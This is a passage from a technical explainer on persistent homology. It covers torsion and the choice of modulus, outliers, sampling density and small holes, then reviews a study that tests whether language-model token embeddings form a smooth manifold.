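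The choice of modulus also affects ordinary closed curves, including the one that goes round twice. At scale 2, its strands join into a twisted band whose edge is the original curve. That edge goes round the band twice, which counts as zero modulo 2, so its bar ends. Modulo 3, the bar continues, and the full space has one bar from 0 to beyond 17, almost the same as the picture with three components. In this example the fold is visible modulo 2 but not modulo 3, while modulo 3 is the better choice for the Klein bottle, so running both is a simple precaution.

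A difference between the two results is informative, but agreement is weaker evidence, because torsion is fragile. Walch (2025), in *Torsion in Persistent Homology and Neural Networks*, repeatedly added noise to the points responsible for torsion in a cloud of 600 points. The torsion disappeared after ten points had moved. Reducing the number of dimensions can also remove torsion. No shape in three-dimensional space can have the torsion of a Klein bottle, so you can't detect a Klein bottle from bars computed on three principal components.

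### Outliers, sparse regions and small holes

All these methods also depend on which points are in the sample. One outlier in the middle of a ring can shorten a real loop's bar, and a few stray points can complete a false loop. *Robustness of Persistent Topological Features and Minimum Homological Cuts*, a 2026 paper, proposes testing for false loops by checking whether a bar survives the removal of any k points. The loop of 12 evenly spaced months would survive the removal of any two months, but not of three in a row.

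If an outlier has damaged a real loop, the remedy is to reduce the outlier's influence. Mahato and Dhar (2025), in *A Robust Persistent Homology*, trim outliers outside and inside the main cloud and prove that the resulting bars approach the true ones as the sample grows. *Topological Learning under Sparsity through Huberized Distance Functionals* (2026) instead uses a more robust distance function. This method recovered all seven loops from seven circles in the plane at a contamination level of 0.385. Clustered outliers and large datasets remain problems for future work.

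Remedies for outliers don't necessarily help with high-dimensional noise. Damrich and colleagues tested a distance that penalises isolated points. On the noisy circle, the check stopped detecting the loop at a lower dimension with this distance than with Euclidean distance. In high dimensions, noise does not put points in the middle of the circle, so there are no central outliers to remove.

Uneven density causes trouble mainly when researchers subsample. Suppose 990 of 1,000 points are on one half of a circle and the other ten are spread evenly over the other half. The full cloud has a clear loop, born at about 0.29 and filled at 1.73. But a random subsample of 100 points contains only one of those ten on average, and about six in ten subsamples leave a gap so wide that the loop never forms. Choosing landmarks as far apart as possible keeps the sparse half, though it also favours outliers.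 If the two kinds of subsample give different results, the points that appear in only one of them are worth examining.

A hole can also be too small for the sample to detect. A loop of radius ρ fills in at about 1.73ρ, so the gaps between points must be well below that. Suppose a torus represents month and hour of the day with two circles of radius 1. Covering it with an even grid whose spacing is a third of the filling scale takes about 120 points. If the hour circle has a radius of only 0.1, the spacing must be ten times smaller, which takes about 1,200 points. With fewer points, the bars may show only the month circle. Persistent homology also missed small holes in modular-addition networks.

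*A Universal Law of Large Numbers for Extreme Cycles* (2026) studies how long-lived loops can become when they arise from random sampling alone. This could help researchers set significance thresholds that reject false holes, but no threshold can recover a hole that the sample is too sparse to show.

### When there may be no manifold

Persistent homology produces bars for any point cloud, whether or not the points come from a smooth manifold. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) test whether token embeddings come from one. These are the vectors a language model uses to represent each token before it processes any context.

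The test counts how many tokens lie within a radius r of a chosen token. On a smooth d-dimensional manifold with evenly spread points, the count grows roughly as r^d, so a log-log plot of the count against r is a straight line with slope d. A significant change in the slope is evidence against a manifold. For example, a small ball around a point near the crossing of a figure eight contains only one strand, so the slope is 1. Once the ball grows enough to reach the other strand, the count rises faster.

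Robinson and colleagues also test a weaker assumption, which they call a fibre bundle. This allows extra directions at small scales, as in a thick string that looks three-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from further away. Its slope can fall as the radius grows but can't rise. The table gives the number of tokens for which they rejected each assumption at a significance level of 0.001:

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fibre bundle rejected, smaller radii | Fibre bundle rejected, larger radii |
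|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

The rejections affect only about one token in a thousand, but a space with even one non-smooth point is not a smooth manifold. Many of these tokens are word fragments or can appear only at the start of a word. Robinson and colleagues suggest that multiple meanings may be one cause, since some, such as "affect" and "monitor", can be either nouns or verbs.

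The evidence supports a weaker claim than the one in the title. The test assumes that the manifold does not bend too sharply or come too close to itself, and the team judged the allowed range of radii by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. A rejection could therefore mean that the manifold is smooth but more sharply curved than they assumed. A rejection also doesn't identify the kind of irregularity. The test did not reject for the other 99.9 per cent of tokens, but that is not evidence that their surroundings are smooth.

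Robinson and colleagues also argue that the embeddings can't form a manifold because the estimated dimension varies so much between tokens. At smaller radii, the middle half of GPT-2's tokens have estimates from 20 to 531. The larger estimates are hard to trust. At the median slope of 389, the number of tokens within the radius would grow from one to the entire vocabulary while the radius grew by 2.8 per cent. Such an estimate depends on tiny differences between distances, as do the bars of a noisy high-dimensional cloud. For Llemma 7B, all three quartiles are 4,096, which is the number of coordinates in each embedding.

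According to a further theorem, under certain conditions almost any transformer would carry irregularities in the embeddings through to its output. Judged by the median dimension at smaller radii, Mistral 7B meets those conditions once it has produced 97 tokens. Robinson and colleagues predict that prompts containing irregular tokens will get less stable answers, but they leave testing this to future work. A trained transformer might also be one of the exceptions the theorem allows.

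None of this rules out a smooth curve for a single concept. The test covers a model's whole vocabulary at the input, while most claims about months, years or character counts concern a small set of activations in later layers. Those activations could form a ring or a curve even if the whole vocabulary is not a manifold.

Applied to such activations, the same test might detect gaps that a loop bar misses. If the weekdays form seven tight clusters, the number of activations inside a growing ball around one activation should level off at the edge of its cluster and rise again when the ball reaches the next day's cluster. The test would need many individual activations for each day, because seven averages are too few to estimate a slope.
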